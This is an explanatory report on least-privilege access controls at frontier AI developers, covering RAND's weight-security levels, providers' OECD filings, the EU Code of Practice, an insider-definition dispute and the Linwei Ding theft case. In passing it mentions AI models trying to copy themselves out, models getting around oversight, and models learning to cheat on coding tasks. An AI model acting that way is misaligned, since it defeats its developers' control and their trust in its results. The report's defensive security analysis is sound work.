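# Least-privilege access on frontier model projects: limiting what developers and training staff can reach, for how long, and whether they can change it

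## What staff can reach on a frontier model project, and what least privilege means

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a person or program gets only the access the current task needs. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, have an unusual mix of things to protect: datasets, training code, large computing clusters, a live service with outside users, and the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines without the company's filters or logs, and the company cannot take the copy back.

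Many employees need some of this access to do their jobs, but very few need all of it. Access can mean being able to read something (and therefore copy it), run it without seeing inside, or change it. Which of these a person needs depends heavily on which stage of the model's production they work on.

### From raw data to a released model

Production begins with data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* reproduces OpenAI's account of what went into its o3 and o4-mini models: public internet material, material from partner companies, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. The engineers who gather and clean this data need to read the raw sources and write to the dataset, but they don't need access to model weights. Far fewer people should be able to read user conversations than public web pages. The data also remains sensitive after training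 starts, because, as Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* warns, a model may memorise its training data and recite it later.

In pretraining, a program feeds the dataset through the model and adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text. Researchers change the training code, start and stop jobs, and watch charts of the error rate. The training program runs under a service account, an identity for a program instead of a person. It uses this account to read the data and periodically save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights so far. Most people who follow the training run want the charts and have no reason to open a checkpoint.

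Least privilege is hard to apply to infrastructure engineers. They replace faulty machines and fix the network, which doesn't require access to the model's contents. But an administrator of an ordinary server can usually read whatever is in its memory, which during a training run includes the weights.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grading program or a second model (a reward model) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing with the OECD, gives this order for the company's Nova models: pretraining on curated data, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, then tuning of the safety filters. An engineer who writes coding tasks for the reinforcement learning stage needs to edit the tasks and see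 how the model does on them, but doesn't need the weights file. Anyone who can edit the scoring can change how the finished model behaves without direct access to the weights, so a list of people with weight access is a poor guide to who could do harm.

Evaluation staff send the model prompts and read its answers, so in most cases they only need an interface for running it. Some of them work for other organisations. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes more than 100 outside red teamers (people who attack a model to find its failures) who tested GPT-4o before launch. Over several months they had access to snapshots from different stages of training. Microsoft keeps its own red team's test results in an environment where every operation requires a custom access request, and external evaluators need credentials before they can send the model anything.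 Auditors need to read a wider range of material than testers do. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists model documentation, training datasets, security configurations and logs of the model's use among the evidence for an audit.

At release, engineers put the weights behind a service. In Amazon's version, the service filters the user's prompt, may add retrieved material, generates an answer, filters the answer, and sends it back. Somebody maintains the component for each step, and the engineer who tunes the output filter needs to change only that filter. A much larger group, including researchers, support staff and product analysts, wants to see how the released model is configured and how it behaves (deployment visibility), but hardly any of them need to change it.

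### What the rule says

In the classic statement of least privilege, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires (*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, 1975). They gave two reasons, neither of which depends on anyone being dishonest. Smaller sets of privileges limit the damage from an accident or error, and they leave investigators fewer programs to check if somebody misuses a privilege.

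Two other principles in the same paper are important in practice. A system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly allowed it, and it should check authority at every access, not just the first. Both appear almost unchanged in current advice. RAND's *Access Controls* passes on recommendations from the Open Web Application Security Project, which publishes security guidance for software developers, to use least privilege, deny access by default and check permissions on every request.

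The difficult part is deciding how narrowly to define "the job". Least privilege permits access to nearly everything if the job is "researcher at this company", but only to a few log files and perhaps one checkpoint, for an afternoon, if the job is "find out why last night's run crashed". Four more terms describe how companies decide this in practice.

A **role** is a named set of permissions that a company gives to people by job, so that nobody has to decide each case separately. A "pretraining researcher" role might let its holders edit training code, submit jobs to the cluster and read the charts, but not open user conversations. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends roles together with least privilege for both model repositories and training environments. The weakness of roles is that when one holder needs an extra permission, the easy fix is to add it to the role, which gives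 it to every holder.

**Standing access** is permission that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it. For example, a researcher might get permission in March to read a checkpoint folder while tracking down a bug. If the bug is fixed within a week but nobody removes the permission, the researcher can still read the folder in October. RAND cites a breakdown of access management into five parts, the last of which is removing rights that people no longer need. Standing access accumulates when a company does the first four parts but neglects the last.

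**Separation of duties** means dividing a process so that no single identity can complete it alone. On a model project, the engineer who trains a new version shouldn't also approve its release. According to NHIMG, an industry site on identity management, least privilege reduces the damage one account can do, while separation of duties makes it harder for one account to take a model through training, evaluation, approval and deployment unilaterally. Even narrow permissions can be dangerous if one account has them at every step. Multi-party approval is a related control that requires at least one other authorised person to agree before access or a change takes effect.

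**Need-to-know** applies the same thinking to information. Saltzer and Schroeder cited the military need-to-know rule as an example of least privilege. Two people may both hold the "evaluator" role on an unreleased model, one testing whether it helps with biological weapons and the other testing its coding. The coding tester does not need the biology transcripts, and so should not read them even if the role allows it.

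### Three ways it goes wrong

One threat is an outsider who tricks an employee into giving up a password or login session, and can then do whatever that employee could. OpenAI names spear phishing, which uses fake messages written for a particular target, among the real-world threats that have led it to adapt its defences. An account that has accumulated years of standing access is much more useful to an attacker than one that can reach a single folder.

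Employees also make mistakes, such as deleting the wrong checkpoint, starting a run on an outdated dataset, or copying weights into storage that half the company can open. A limit only has to be in place to prevent these mistakes, because nobody is trying to get around it.

A malicious insider misuses access the organisation gave them, for instance to sell the weights or to slip in training examples that plant a hidden behaviour. They have a real account and a plausible reason to be in the system, and may know what the logs record.

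The usual limits do very different amounts of good against these three:

| Limit | Stolen employee account | Employee's mistake | Malicious insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to one's own component only | Confines the thief to that employee's component | Confines the damage to that component | Protects every component except the insider's own |
| Training environment closed to people not on the run | Makes most employees' accounts useless for reaching the run | Prevents accidents by people outside the run | Stops insiders outside the run, and nobody on it |
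| Time-limited access | Often leaves the thief with nothing until they make a request, which may expose them | Shortens the period in which a slip can do damage | Weak, since the insider has a believable reason to ask; it does leave a record |
| Read-only access | Prevents tampering, allows copying | Prevents nearly all accidental changes | Prevents sabotage, allows theft |
| Multi-party approval | Holds unless the thief has a second account or the approver isn't paying attention | Catches the errors a second person would notice | Forces the insider to find an accomplice or a careless approver |

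The read-only row matters most for weights. Anyone who can read a file can copy it, so as far as theft goes, read-only access to the weights is full access. Read-only permissions make sense for configurations, dashboards and logs. For weights, the useful restriction is to let people run the model through an interface without being able to open the file.

The last column shows the limits of least privilege. Even if every employee has only the access their task needs, some tasks need the weights. The rule allows an insider with one of those tasks to reach the weights, so the company has to rely on a second person's approval and on monitoring how people use their access. OpenAI and Microsoft both report monitoring for insider threats alongside their access limits.

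### What providers have said in public

On a model project, least privilege would mostly mean three practices: limiting developers to the components they work on, closing training environments to people who aren't working on the run, and giving only time-limited or read-only access to deployed systems. The obvious place to look for company commitments to these practices is the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which grew out of a process the G7 countries began in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched the voluntary framework in February 2025 and received 25 reports in the first round. It asks participants how they keep weights, algorithms, servers and datasets in a secure environment "with limited access controls in place", and whether they have a programme to detect insider threats.

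In 2025 filings, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and the Japanese developer ABEJA all address staff access in some form, but none of the five states all three practices: limiting what staff can reach, how long they can reach it, and whether they can change it.

Microsoft's answer, of 15 April 2025, comes closest. Microsoft writes that it separates development from production in its AI environments, "follows least privilege principles, and uses just-in-time access control". Just-in-time access is time-limited access that is granted on request and ends automatically. The company applies the same idea to physical access at its datacentres, where "personnel with an approved business need are granted time-limited access", and it logs the requests and searches them for anomalies. The answer covers time limits reasonably well, but it doesn't mention confining developers to components or giving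 them read-only roles. Separating development from production keeps unfinished work away from live systems, but every developer could still be able to reach every training run.

OpenAI filed on the same day. It describes strict controls on unreleased weights, "granting access only to individuals whose roles require it", and secure research environments. For testing pre-release models, it describes environments with audit logs that are open only to approved users. The filing is the clearest in the group about who may reach unreleased weights. Still, access depends on a person's role rather than their current task, and OpenAI gives no time limits, so a role could "require" access for years.

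The other three give less detail. Amazon reported on 31 October 2025 that it tests models in access-controlled computing environments, and pointed to its published safety framework for details. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), also filed on 15 April, has no access details and refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub. ABEJA's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), from 18 November, states that the company sets access according to the importance of the information asset. That's a sensible way to decide what to protect first, but it doesn't specify who gets access or for how long.

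Isolation of the training environment appears more readily in guidance than in these filings. RAND recommends it, partly to limit what an attacker gains from one compromised component. P-SSCRM, a framework for software supply-chain security, includes a control, *E.3.2 Environmental separation*, for keeping the model training environment separate from those for development, build, test and deployment. These recommendations are not evidence that any particular company follows them.

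The filings are weak evidence of what companies actually do. The OECD publishes the answers without reviewing or verifying them, and Brookings, a Washington think tank that studied the framework, recommended stronger verification. The OECD also tells companies to leave out confidential information, and a security team would want to keep the details of who can reach the weights confidential, so a company that doesn't mention read-only roles may still have them. The comparison covers only 2025, and the OECD lists newer reports from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic dated 2 October 2026.

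## How strict the limits should be: security levels, codes and laws

A company needs to decide who its access limits have to stop before it can decide how strict they should be. Basic permissions will keep a curious employee out of a checkpoint folder, but they won't do much against a foreign intelligence service that can threaten that employee's family. The published frameworks start with what someone could do with the stolen weights, then consider who would want to do it and what it would take to stop them.

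The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a security standard called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2024). Security under ASL-3 had to hold against criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It didn't have to hold against a state that targeted Anthropic specifically, for example by compromising an insider. Anthropic's reason was that testing should confirm the model would add little to the harm such a state could already do.

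Another framework, apparently Google DeepMind's, ties each dangerous capability to a numbered security level. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it assigns level 2 to models that give real help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and level 3 to models that could greatly speed up AI research, since a thief could use one to build something stronger. For models that can automate the research, the framework recommends level 4 without committing to it, and adds that the whole frontier field would have to adopt it.

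### RAND's five levels

Those numbers come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which Anthropic also lists as guidance to follow "where appropriate". RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including security staff at frontier companies and national security officials, and sorted attackers into five grades. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against one grade. For each level, RAND lists the measures it estimates to be the minimum, including all those from the levels below.

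| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who may reach the weights | Where the weights are | Insider programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Relevant groups of employees, with no number given | Mostly in an ordinary commercial cloud | None |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | The full relevant development team | On servers only, never laptops; extra copies must meet the same rules | None |
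| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access | In a few centrally managed places; staff can't make further copies | Background checks for everyone, and repeat screening for people with weight access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Same caps as SL3 | On physically separate systems, with hardware limits on outgoing data | Two tiers, with the stricter one for people who reach the weights directly |
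| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Same caps, and nobody works on the system alone | On a fully isolated network, or in special devices that can run the model but can't output its weights | Same as SL4, plus physical protection for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material |

The biggest change for staff comes between SL2 and SL3. The term "least privilege" already appears at SL1, but there it means a few broad roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. At SL2 the security team must remove permissions people no longer need, but the whole relevant development team can still have access to the weights, and everyone on it may be able to copy them. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

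RAND's scores for individual attacks help explain why insiders first appear at SL3. The experts estimated how likely each grade of attacker was to get useful help from an employee by bribery or persuasion at a company with only basic security. Their rounded guesses were 20 percent or less for the two weakest grades and 60 to 80 percent for the most capable attackers in the SL3 grade.

At SL3, authorised users can no longer simply open the weights file. They have to go through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND caps the number of people according to how much freedom the interface gives them:

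- Up to 100 people may run whatever code they like on the weights, on a system that limits how much data comes out.
- Up to 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network that nobody can carry storage devices into or out of.
- Up to 20 may make copies of the weights. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Nobody keeps any of these permissions indefinitely, and at least two people have to approve each change to sensitive code. The company checks every employee's background and extensively screens people with access to the weights every six months. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US defence study which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data out, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

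Even with a limit on output, the number of people with access matters. RAND's example is a quota of 1 GB a month per researcher. At that rate, one researcher would need 1,000 months to smuggle out a 1 TB model. But RAND also suggests allowing up to 50 accounts with a quota, and an attacker who controlled all 50 could take the same file in 20 months. RAND advises treating the useful size of the weights as a tenth of the real size or less, because a thief can store the numbers less precisely and may not need all of them. At a tenth, the theft would take two months. Fifty fully used quotas would also let out 60 percent of a 1 TB model in a year, while RAND's suggested ceiling for the whole system is 1 percent. Anyone who borrows these figures should first redo the calculation for their own model.

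SL4 and SL5 add other controls without lowering the caps. At SL4, RAND wants an insider-threat programme for everyone on the internal network. People with direct access to the weights would also be covered by a second programme, comparable to the one the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. Changes to the code that guards the weights have to wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker with two stolen accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight. At SL5 there is no way to recover a lost encryption key, which also rules out emergency access through a spare key. RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. Work on SL5 has continued, and a separate *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites RAND's report.

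The caps of 100, 50 and 20 are not very solid, as RAND's experts particularly disagreed about the number of authorised people. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's solution was to restrict the interfaces, so that more people can work with the model while few can copy it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) repeats the advice to reduce the number of authorised people, but it cites RAND for this and so isn't independent support. The distinction between running code, working directly and making copies seems more useful than the exact figures.

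RAND describes its lists as a calibration tool, not a compliance standard, and companies use that flexibility. In the framework that ties capabilities to levels, the developer promises security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels, by which it means their goals and principles, not the detailed benchmarks. A company could therefore claim alignment with SL3 while giving 400 people access to the weights.

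The levels also cover only theft. RAND left tampering out of scope, along with the protection of training data and source code. A project could meet every SL3 measure for its weights while half the company could edit the reward model, so it has to set separate limits on who can change things.

### Where laboratories stand

No frontier company publishes an audited security level. The best available estimate is an informal one that Lisa Thiergart gave on 30 May 2025 in a conference talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). She estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She said that this was her own assessment and that none of it was public. The estimate is now more than 16 months old. Thiergart also co-leads an industry task force that exists because its members think security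 is too weak, and that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5.

Thiergart also said in the talk that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still held model weights. RAND bans this at SL2, so a laboratory where it happened hadn't fully met SL2, whatever other protections it had.

Public commitments are just as uneven. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers commit to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly RAND's SL3 goal, while others have made no public security commitment. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted one or arguably two irreversible leaks of leading models by early 2024, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Both can be true if leaks don't count as thefts. The absence of documented thefts is also weak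 evidence of good security, because a company may not notice that its weights were copied, or may notice and not disclose it.

### What companies have promised and what the law requires

A security team can directly implement a rule that specifies who gets access. If the rule specifies only a result, such as "nobody steals the weights", the team has to choose the limits itself and then defend its choice.

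In July 2023 several companies signed up to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a list of eight voluntary commitments. The third commits them to limiting access to unreleased weights "to those whose job function requires it", running a robust programme for detecting insider threats, and storing and working with the weights in a suitably secure environment. The commitments took effect immediately, but those that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any released at the time. The companies intended to keep to them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. No law enforces them, and nobody is responsible for auditing the access limits.

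"Job function" is also looser than least privilege. Like the role-based wording in OpenAI's OECD filing, it sets no time limit, so it permits years of standing access.

Anthropic planned more checks in its October 2024 policy. For ASL-3, these were independent validation of its threat assessments, a sample-based audit of whether the controls worked in practice, and regular attacks by expert outside testers. It also expected to minimise and monitor access to weights. But the company would report the audit findings to its own management, so outsiders would mostly have to rely on its account of the results.

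The EU's AI Act is binding, while the Code of Practice for general-purpose models is an optional way to comply with it. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

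The chapter's main security commitment requires companies that sign to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for their models and physical infrastructure, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This includes protection against insider risks. Security is adequate when the remaining risk from theft, unauthorised access or unauthorised release is acceptable. The duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. The security measures are listed in Appendix 4, which a team building to the Code needs to use because the main commitment doesn't specify which employees can have access.

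The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines attackers more exactly. Its glossary describes an outside non-state threat as comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and no initial access to the company. Insider threats include senior managers, disgruntled employees, planted spies and accidental leaks. They also include AI models that try to copy themselves out, so a company's access rules must cover models as well as people.

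The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that have to turn these requirements into a policy. It was written by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and draws mainly on the Code's chapter, although METR warns that the template may not fully comply. Its measures for unreleased weights include encryption and limits on unmonitored internal access. A company could satisfy the wording on access by monitoring more people, without reducing the number who have access.

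California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes it as requiring laboratories to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their own frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This gives a company a good reason to restrict what its staff and their AI tools can reach, but the law requires a result and doesn't specify who may hold which permission.

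New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Before treating it or Illinois's SB 315 as an access rule, a compliance team should check whether the law limits who can reach the model weights or only requires the weights to be secure. The team should also check whether the law requires someone outside the company to audit compliance.

### Who counts as an insider

One definition can greatly narrow a security commitment. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in May 2025, Anthropic divided insiders into two groups. "Sophisticated" insiders had "persistent access" to systems that process model weights, or could request time-limited access to them. All other insiders were basic. Anthropic then removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

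The words "can request" mean that an engineer with no access today still belongs to the sophisticated group if the system would let them ask for it tomorrow. If a company replaced all of its standing access with time-limited access, that would be a real improvement, but it wouldn't shrink the excluded group.

A public argument followed about how many people the exclusion covered. A critic pointed out that cloud companies run many of the machines that process Anthropic's weights, and that some of their executives and data centre staff can reach those machines. Read literally, the definition seemed to include these people too, and the critic put the total at 2,000 to 3,000. The critic and others the critic asked had first thought the exclusion covered about 50 to 100 people. If the cloud staff were not excluded, Anthropic was promising to stop them from stealing the weights, and the critic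 doubted that it could.

Anthropic said it applied ASL-3 protection in every cloud environment it used. One employee, who noted that the decision wasn't theirs, had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves. On that reading, Anthropic still promises to stop a technician who can physically reach the server but isn't authorised to access the weights. The employee didn't believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and expected that more Anthropic staff than outsiders had it. The employee also couldn't explain why the policy referred to systems that process weights if it meant the weights themselves.

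They also disagreed about whether physical access is enough to get past the protections. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited time alone with the hardware have a long record of getting in. The review doesn't fully settle the disagreement, because a system that keeps administrators from logging in may still be vulnerable to someone who takes the machine apart.

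The critic later accepted that the number of outsiders with authorised access might only be in the tens, but the two sides never agreed on whether Anthropic was meeting its own policy. The critic has the better case on the wording, because access to a system is different from permission to open a file. The actual risk is much harder to judge, since Anthropic didn't give a count.

Version 3.0 of the policy, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, so the definition in version 2.2 may no longer describe what Anthropic promises. The distinction between unsophisticated and sophisticated insiders is still in use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a laboratory whose security is designed to resist unsophisticated insiders and whose threat model excludes sophisticated ones.

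The critic suggested a separate, explicit exception for cloud providers or, failing that, a clear definition of "insider". A company writing its own exclusion could also define the group by a specific permission in its access system. It could then count everyone who holds or can request that permission, including contractors and cloud staff, and write the number into the policy.

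## Limiting developers to the components they work on

Limiting who can open the weights protects only one component. A company can deal with the others in five steps:

1. List the components, including every copy. A checkpoint may also sit in a backup, in a researcher's scratch folder, or on a machine somebody once used for debugging.
2. Rank each component twice, by the harm a leak would do and by the harm a quiet change would do. A leak of user conversations could hurt thousands of people, but hardly anyone gains from editing an old one.
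3. Name one person as the owner of each component, who decides on requests for access.
4. Write a role table that shows whether each role may read, run or change each component.
5. Remove every permission that isn't in the table, for programs as well as people.

The last step is the most likely to break things, because a nightly job may depend on a forgotten permission. It helps to spend a few weeks logging which permissions people and programs use, then remove the unused ones in batches, starting with the highest-ranked components.

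The table below is for an invented company. "Run" means using a component through a tool without opening it. "Change" includes reading. "Request" means the person can ask for read access for a named task, which expires automatically.

| Component (harm if leaked / changed) | Data engineer | Pretraining researcher | Reinforcement learning researcher | Infrastructure engineer | Serving engineer | Safety researcher |
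|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data (medium / high) | Change | Read | – | – | – | Request |
| Pretraining code (high / high) | – | Change | – | Run | – | Request |
| Reward models and graders (medium / high) | – | – | Change | – | – | Read |
| Weights and checkpoints (very high / high) | – | Run | Run | – | – | Run |
| Evaluation tests (medium / high) | Run | Run | Run | – | Run | Change |
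| Safety classifiers (medium / high) | – | – | – | – | Run | Change |
| Serving code and settings (medium / high) | – | – | – | Read | Change | Read |
| User conversations (high / low) | Run | – | – | – | – | Request |

Nobody in these six roles can open the weights. Researchers run the model through an interface, while the training and serving programs open the weights file under separate service accounts. The dash for infrastructure engineers in the weights row is a goal, because administrators can read the weights in a server's memory unless the training cluster itself is changed.

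"Run" access also helps in some cases where people seem to need read access. For example, data engineers could keep test questions out of the training data by running a program that reports which documents overlap with a test without showing them the questions.

Each column shows what one person could do with all their permissions together. Safety researchers have permissions in all eight rows, while no other role has them in more than four. They have good reasons for this. For example, someone investigating whether a model has learned to cheat on coding tasks may have to compare the grader, the training data and the finished model's behaviour, which belong to three different teams.

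This also makes a safety researcher's account the most useful one for an attacker to steal. The hypothetical company therefore gives these researchers standing read access to the graders and the serving settings, but requires them to request access to the data, code and conversations. They can edit a safety classifier, but a serving engineer has to deploy the new version. Someone else should also approve their changes to the evaluation tests, because a person who can edit a test could change it so that a dangerous model passes.

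### How much a shorter list helps

Suppose this company starts with 1,000 people who can read the weights, because the checkpoint folders inherited their permissions from a general engineering drive, and that an attacker has a 0.5% chance each year of taking over any one account. Each account then has a 99.5% chance of not being taken over that year. If takeovers are independent, the chance that an attacker takes over at least one account in a year is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%.

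The company then applies its role table. A few jobs still need the weights file itself, such as repairing a damaged checkpoint or converting the weights to another number format. For these, the company keeps a separate list of 40 named people who can access the file. The chance that at least one of them is compromised falls to 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%.

The assumption that accounts are compromised independently is weak. All 1,000 people probably log in through the same system and use laptops with the same management software, and a single phishing campaign can reach everyone in an afternoon. If an attacker breaks the login system, every account is compromised, and a list of 40 is no safer than a list of 1,000. Such clustering makes compromises rarer than the formula suggests, but much worse when they happen. The average number of compromised accounts is a safer figure to plan with because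 it doesn't depend on independence. Cutting the list from 1,000 people to 40 lowers that average from five a year to 0.2, or one every five years.

A bigger problem is that the 0.5% rate will probably rise, because an attacker who wants the weights will try to find out who the 40 people are and concentrate on them. If the rate rises to 2% per person, the chance of at least one compromise is 55%. At just under 12% per person, it is back to 99%. The company would therefore have to give the people still on the list extra protection, such as separate laptops for weight work, which is much cheaper for 40 people than for 1,000.

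### Amazon's account of its own limits

Few companies have described limits this specific. Amazon's statement of its safety practices, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists least privilege, need-to-know and separation of duties among the company's security principles. No engineer can check in code until another engineer has inspected it. Amazon also uses tools that reduce or eliminate the need for people to handle data directly, which is the same idea as "run" in the role table.

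The most exact limits are on physical entry to buildings. Amazon requires employees who don't work inside a data centre every day to apply for entry and give a valid business reason. If Amazon approves the request, the permission lasts for a limited time and covers only the layer of the data centre that the employee needs. Amazon logs and monitors the visits.

This access is limited by component and by time, and it would be a good template for access to a training run. But the statement describes no comparable limits on access to the weights of Titan, Amazon's own family of models at the time. Amazon wrote only that its "logical and physical security" protects them, without listing roles or numbers. The statement is also three years old and is the company's own account. Amazon mentions independent assessments of its cloud security but gives no findings about who could open Titan's weights.

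### What Linwei Ding could reach at Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI developer involves design documents rather than model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), worked on software that helped graphics processors (GPUs) run efficiently in Google's AI data centres.

Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied the contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, he was negotiating with one Chinese AI company, and he later founded another.

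Google logged file transfers, required two-factor login and compared badge records with login locations. In December 2023 it noticed Ding uploading more files from China, but he told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google found the earlier uploads only after it learned, on about 29 December, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload.

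Prosecutors and the defense gave very different accounts of how many other people could open the files. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose job duties related to the subject. Ding's lawyers told the jury that over 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported. They argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because Google hadn't taken reasonable measures to keep them secret.

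The jury convicted him anyway, on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The verdict doesn't settle how many people had access, because "reasonable measures" is a much weaker standard than least privilege. A company could meet it while letting thousands of people read a document they don't need.

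Would component limits have stopped him? The indictment sorts the stolen material into seven categories, which makes a rough estimate possible:

- Three categories cover Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the machines and software built around them. A GPU software engineer has the weakest claim to these.
- Two cover GPU machines and GPU software. This was his field, and no sensible role table would have kept him out of all of it.
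- Two cover a custom network card. Google used the card to improve its GPU products, so he could plausibly have needed some of this.

On this reading, strict limits might have kept three to five of the seven categories away from him. This is a high estimate, because it assumes Google would have defined his job as "GPU software". According to the indictment, his responsibilities entitled him to confidential information about the data centres' hardware, their software platform, and the AI models they supported. If that is right, Google tied access to job duties but defined his duties so broadly that the limit restricted very little.

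Limits also wouldn't have caught him any sooner. He could have copied the GPU documents the same way, and they might have been enough for the business he had in mind.

On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of Linwei Ding's conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He removed the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but he left the theft counts in place. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding is appealing.

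### Why ideas are harder to divide than files

Google's secrets were in documents, which have permissions, but much of what a frontier company knows is also in its employees' heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report from July, extended RAND's work on weights to "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A new way of cleaning training data would count, as would training settings that halve the computing power needed.

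Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a huge weights file, but they don't protect an idea that fits into a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design most language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The report found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal.

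The same idea also tends to exist in several places. A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal write-up and in the memories of the people who developed it, so locking the code repository restricts access to only one of them. An engineer who changes teams will still remember the recipe after the company removes their folder permissions.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds from then on, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to use it.

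Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories. Most come from RAND's earlier list of ways to steal model weights, but six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, and getting information from former employees. The experts worried most about these human routes. They also rated some methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords or badly configured permissions, as feasible even for amateurs.

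The report's main answer is compartments, which are groups of related ideas that only people on a list may know. It defines five insight security levels, matched to the same five grades of attacker as the security levels for model weights. It shows how the levels differ through one request at an imaginary company, where a researcher who chooses training data wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data.

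| Level | How the company separates ideas | What the researcher gets | What a thief gets by taking over her account or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No separation beyond a company login | The full recipe, from the other team's files | Every team's ideas |
| 2 | Teams share only what others need, by custom | A summary, after her manager asks the other team's lead | Her own team's material and the summary |
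| 3 | Compartments with codewords, lists of members and monitored transfers | A cleaned-up summary, through a logged channel | The summary; asking many teams for material sets off an alert |
| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | A summary that two people approved, marked so that the company can trace a leak to her copy | Nothing more about the recipe, even with full control of her team's servers |
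| 5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | A summary carried over by hand; she doesn't know who works on the recipe | Nothing more; reaching the recipe takes a separate operation |

From level 2 up, the developer gets a summary, which is all she needs. Her question was how the recipe responds to different data, and someone on the other team can answer that without telling her how the recipe works. This is roughly like "run" access, which lets someone use a model without reading its weights.

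The compartment lists at level 3 are also stricter than role-based access because they name individuals. A new hire with the right job title can't access a compartment until someone adds them to its list.

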